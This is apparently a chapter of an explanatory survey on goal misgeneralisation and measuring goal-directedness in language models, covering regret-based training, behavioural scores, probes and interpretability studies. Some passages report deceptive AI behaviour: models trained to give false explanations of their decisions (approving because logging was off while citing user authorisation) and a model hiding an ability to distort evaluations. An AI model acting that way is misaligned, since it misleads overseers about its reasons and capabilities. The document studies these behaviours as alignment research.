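But a designer has to know which situations to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how training could find them automatically. Suppose a mouse scores 1 for reaching a piece of cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible score,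 it may stop with this policy. If the cheese is somewhere else in 95% of later mazes, the mouse's score could fall to 0.05. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training always allows this kind of failure when the situations that would reveal the wrong goal are rare enough.

Their alternative is to train against an adversary that picks the mazes with the highest regret, which is the gap between the mouse's score and the best possible score. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary picks only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the regret rises to 1. A mouse whose regret stays within 0.01 whatever the adversary picks is therefore within 0.01 of the best score on any later mix of the same mazes. In grid worlds, existing methods based on this idea led to less misgeneralisation than ordinary training, though they didn't always find a policy with such low regret.

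The guarantee assumes that the designer can train the system in the situations that reveal its goal, and that the reward is reliable there. The second assumption is doubtful when the reward is learned from people, because situations that are rare in training are often rare in people's lives too, which leaves few human choices to learn from. An adversary that searches for high regret would then concentrate training on the situations where the learned reward is most likely to be wrong.

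### Ability and pursuit

The CoinRun agent was obviously capable of reaching the coin. Often it is less clear whether a system failed because it couldn't do something or because it wasn't trying, and MEG doesn't separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that does:

goal-directedness = (observed score − baseline score) / (score with full use of abilities − baseline score)

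The baseline is a policy that acts at random. Suppose this policy scores 2 and the system scores 6, but the system would score 10 if it used all its relevant abilities. Its goal-directedness is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5, because it closes half the gap between the baseline and the score it could reach. A weaker system that also scores 6, but could score no higher, has a goal-directedness of 1.

The 10 is difficult to estimate. Everitt and colleagues do it by testing a system's abilities separately and then simulating how well it would do if it used them all in a larger task. In their tasks, the system builds towers from three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high.

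- In Information Gathering, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%.
- In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Plan and Execute adds the job of building those towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appear.
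- The Combined Task also hides the heights, so the model has to measure the blocks first.

Measuring shows how the method works. One measurement of an 8 cm block has a typical error of 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements reduces this to 0.2 cm. The researchers asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that makes errors of that size and picks the two blocks it believes are tallest. If the real model built shorter towers than the simulated one, it wasn't using its full ability to measure.

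Everitt and colleagues tested three versions of Gemini, three of GPT and two of Claude in March and April 2025. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued the task without taking them.

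The goal-directedness scores differed from ordinary performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they built towers about as well as they did in a separate test. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers in the separate test but did no better than the others on Plan and Execute, so its goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

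These models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the method matters more than the ranking. Its main assumption is that a model performs as well as it can on the small tests. If it doesn't, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness, and a model that hid an ability completely could score 1. The score also reflects only the goal in the prompt, but developers often train models to be brief, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity effectively.

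### Classifiers for goals

Since behaviour leaves these questions open, some researchers look inside the network. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, train a classifier to distinguish policies made for a goal from others. In the simplest version, they generate some policies at random and others by choosing a random reward function and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. If there are equally many of each, and p is the classifier's probability that a policy came from a reward function, then

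goal-directedness = p / (1 − p)

A policy with p = 0.8 therefore scores 4, meaning it is four times as likely to have come from a reward function as from random choice.

The experiment used 10,000 small environments with ten states each. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that left it in the same state. Policies made for a reward did this less often. The clue is reasonable on average, but a system whose goal was to stay in one state would look as if it had no goal.

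For language models, Xu and Rivera used a rough analogue of these policies. They trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some versions got feedback on every token of text, and others on one random token per sequence. They treated the versions with sparse feedback as more goal-directed, because a sparse reward requires an agent to plan ahead. A classifier learned to tell the versions apart from their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. It also worked on models trained with a different set of maths problems, and it correctly placed models given feedback on ten tokens between the other two kinds. This is good evidence that training leaves a recognisable trace, but weak evidence about goals, because a model given feedback on one token per sequence isn't obviously pursuing anything that a model given feedback on every token isn't.

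Rajcic and Søgaard object to the idea of reading goals from a network's internals. They argue that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so there may be no common pattern for a classifier to find. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether classifiers could identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

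The experiment is less damaging than it looks. Anyone could probably identify a network's task by running it on some examples, so the weights contained that information, but not in a form the classifiers could use. Xu and Rivera used activations instead of raw weights, and compared versions of a single model. The experiment is still a good reason not to expect a classifier trained on one kind of system to work on another.

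Their other objection is harder to answer. A mouse might search for cheese while representing only "something yellow". Its goal then depends partly on the yellow things around it being cheese, which nobody could discover by examining the mouse's brain. This is a version of the pointers problem in which the researcher is trying to work out what the machine's concepts refer to.

### A language model in a grid world

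*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one kind of information from a network's activations. The study used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model was given a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time.

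The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and in layout from completely open to mazes with no loops. For each combination of size and wall density, the researchers made ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. They counted a move as correct if it was on a shortest path to the goal. Accuracy fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 67% in mazes.

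They then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, and none had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This counts against the idea that the model had simply learned a habit like the CoinRun agent's "move right".

Adding keys produced stranger results. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. About 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those headed towards the key, or roughly one move in fifty overall. In a third set of grids, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time.

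Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B associates keys with making progress in games. Langosco and colleagues found a similar attraction to keys in an agent that earned rewards only for opening chests. They trained it where keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful it collected far more than it could use. But GPT-OSS-20B's prompt also included a long paragraph explaining what keys were for and stating that the model must pick one up before opening a door. The model's detours may therefore partly reflect a misreading of the instructions instead of a goal left over from training. Removing that paragraph from the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

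### What the probes found

Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to classify each square of the grid as agent, goal, wall or empty, to find out what the model recorded about the grid. The probe was right about 70% of the time, compared with 39% for a simpler linear probe on 11 × 11 grids. The decoded map usually marked the correct squares for the agent and the goal, but it also marked several of their neighbours, and it showed walls poorly. Even on the largest grids, the probe's best estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two steps on average.

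A blurry map could explain some of the model's mistakes. A person who takes a wrong turn because of a bad map is still trying to reach the destination. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with what the model did:

| Grid size | Moves correct in the real grid | Moves correct on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were correct on the decoded map |
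|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the wrong moves made sense on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of the matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves, and often two are good. At every grid size, the model's moves also fit the real grid at least as well as they fit the decoded map. Among moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right in the real grid, depending on its size, so the model was probably using information that the probe had missed.

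Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about the grid and 66.5% afterwards, where guessing would give 25%. For longer plans, the probe was more accurate before reasoning, when it got all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of the map also fell during reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Reasoning seems to replace a rough picture of the whole route with a clearer choice of the next move.

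### Information that is present but not in control

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal, recorded the model's activations, and copied them into a run on the original grid. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it when they copied the activations either at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. The information that guides a move therefore seems to be spread across many layers, even though a probe can read some of it from one.

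*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) took this further with the same model and a 9 × 9 grid containing a key and a door. It used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and IRL to estimate how much the model valued each state. The gap is how much expected value a move loses compared with the best move, given those beliefs. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the model believes it is in a square where going up is worth 1 and going left is worth 0, and a 30% chance that it believes it is in a square where those values are reversed. Going up has an expected value of 0.7 and going left 0.3, so a model that goes left has a gap of 0.4.

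Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the researchers made the model answer immediately and 0.27 when they let it reason first. The gap shrank even though the probes became worse at reading the model's position. Okcu and colleagues conclude that some failures come from how the model turns information into action, not from missing information. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to walk through it.

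The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. The inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the improvement could come from a better estimate.

Editing the model's written reasoning affected its choice of move much more than editing any of the internal features tested. Adding a sentence that claimed the model's second choice was correct changed its move every time when its confidence in the move it would eventually make was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when its confidence was 95% or above. Adding a pattern of activations associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more than a random pattern did. But reading the reasoning isn't enough either, because the model typically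 settled on a move about halfway through and kept writing.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested such tools on 720 small language models. They had trained the models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, so they knew the right answer. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false one. A model of the last kind might approve a request because logging was off but cite the user's authorisation. Another language model, acting as the investigator, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest.

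Asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool when its explanations were truthful. When they were missing or false, the best tools, which estimate how much each input affects the decision, raised accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other tools gave no reliable benefit, apparently because they mostly detected what the inputs were rather than which ones mattered. The hidden rules used at most four inputs, so a complicated goal in a large model is likely to be harder to find.

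### Goals in larger models

Researchers know much less about the internals of the largest models, but recent tests of their behaviour show similar gaps between what they can do and what they pursue. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight frontier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, software and research tasks. The models' success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when the instruction stated only some of the requirements than when it stated all of them. Feedback on the consequences of their work over four attempts didn't close the gap.

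The models did far better with full instructions, so they could evidently do much of the work. They lacked either the ability to infer the missing requirements or the tendency to look for them. In a separate analysis of 100 real conversations with coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project. The rest could not, so the agents would sometimes have had to ask the user.

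Other tests look at how consistently a model keeps track of its goal. *Push Your Agent* (2026) measures whether agents keep working until they have completed a required number of items, and finds that strong commercial agents still struggle when that number is high. These products include hidden prompts, memory and automatic retries, so it is hard to tell whether the model itself is responsible for the results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), models played the board game Risk, and Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Across all the models, players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plan mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. But Gemini mentioned the objective more often when it was already winning, so a strong position may explain both the plans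 and the gains.

The numbers from the grid worlds probably won't carry over to these models. Arghal and colleagues used a fairly small model on its lowest reasoning setting and showed it the whole grid. When they hid parts of the grid, even GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked unnecessarily and headed for dead ends it had already seen. It is more likely to hold for these models that a network can contain information without acting on it, because Zhong and colleagues found something similar in a different model and task.

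### Checking a system trained on learned goals

Suppose a company has inferred Miriam's goals and trained an assistant on the resulting reward function. In every training example, the assistant protected her from flu by booking an injection. The company can now give the assistant the option of booking the equally effective pill that Miriam would prefer. If the assistant still books the injection, the checks in this section can help explain why.

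The company should start by scoring both options with the learned reward function. If the injection scores higher, the mistake was in inferring what Miriam wants, and the assistant is faithfully pursuing the wrong goal. If the pill scores higher, the company can ask the assistant to order one as a separate task. If the assistant can't, the problem is a missing ability. If it can, it may have failed to notice that the pill was available, which a probe or a direct question might reveal, or it may have learned to pursue injections.

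No check of this kind can show that the learned reward function is right. An assistant could get a perfect score for goal-directedness while pursuing a reward that misrepresents Miriam, and only evidence from Miriam herself would reveal the error. The company also can't test for the difference until it thinks of the pill or has a simulator that can generate such cases.

Looking inside the assistant doesn't avoid this problem. Arghal and colleagues could train their probes because they knew what was in every square of the grid. A company that wanted a probe for "Miriam is protected from flu" would have to train it on examples of her being protected, and if she had an injection in all of them, the probe might learn to detect injections instead.
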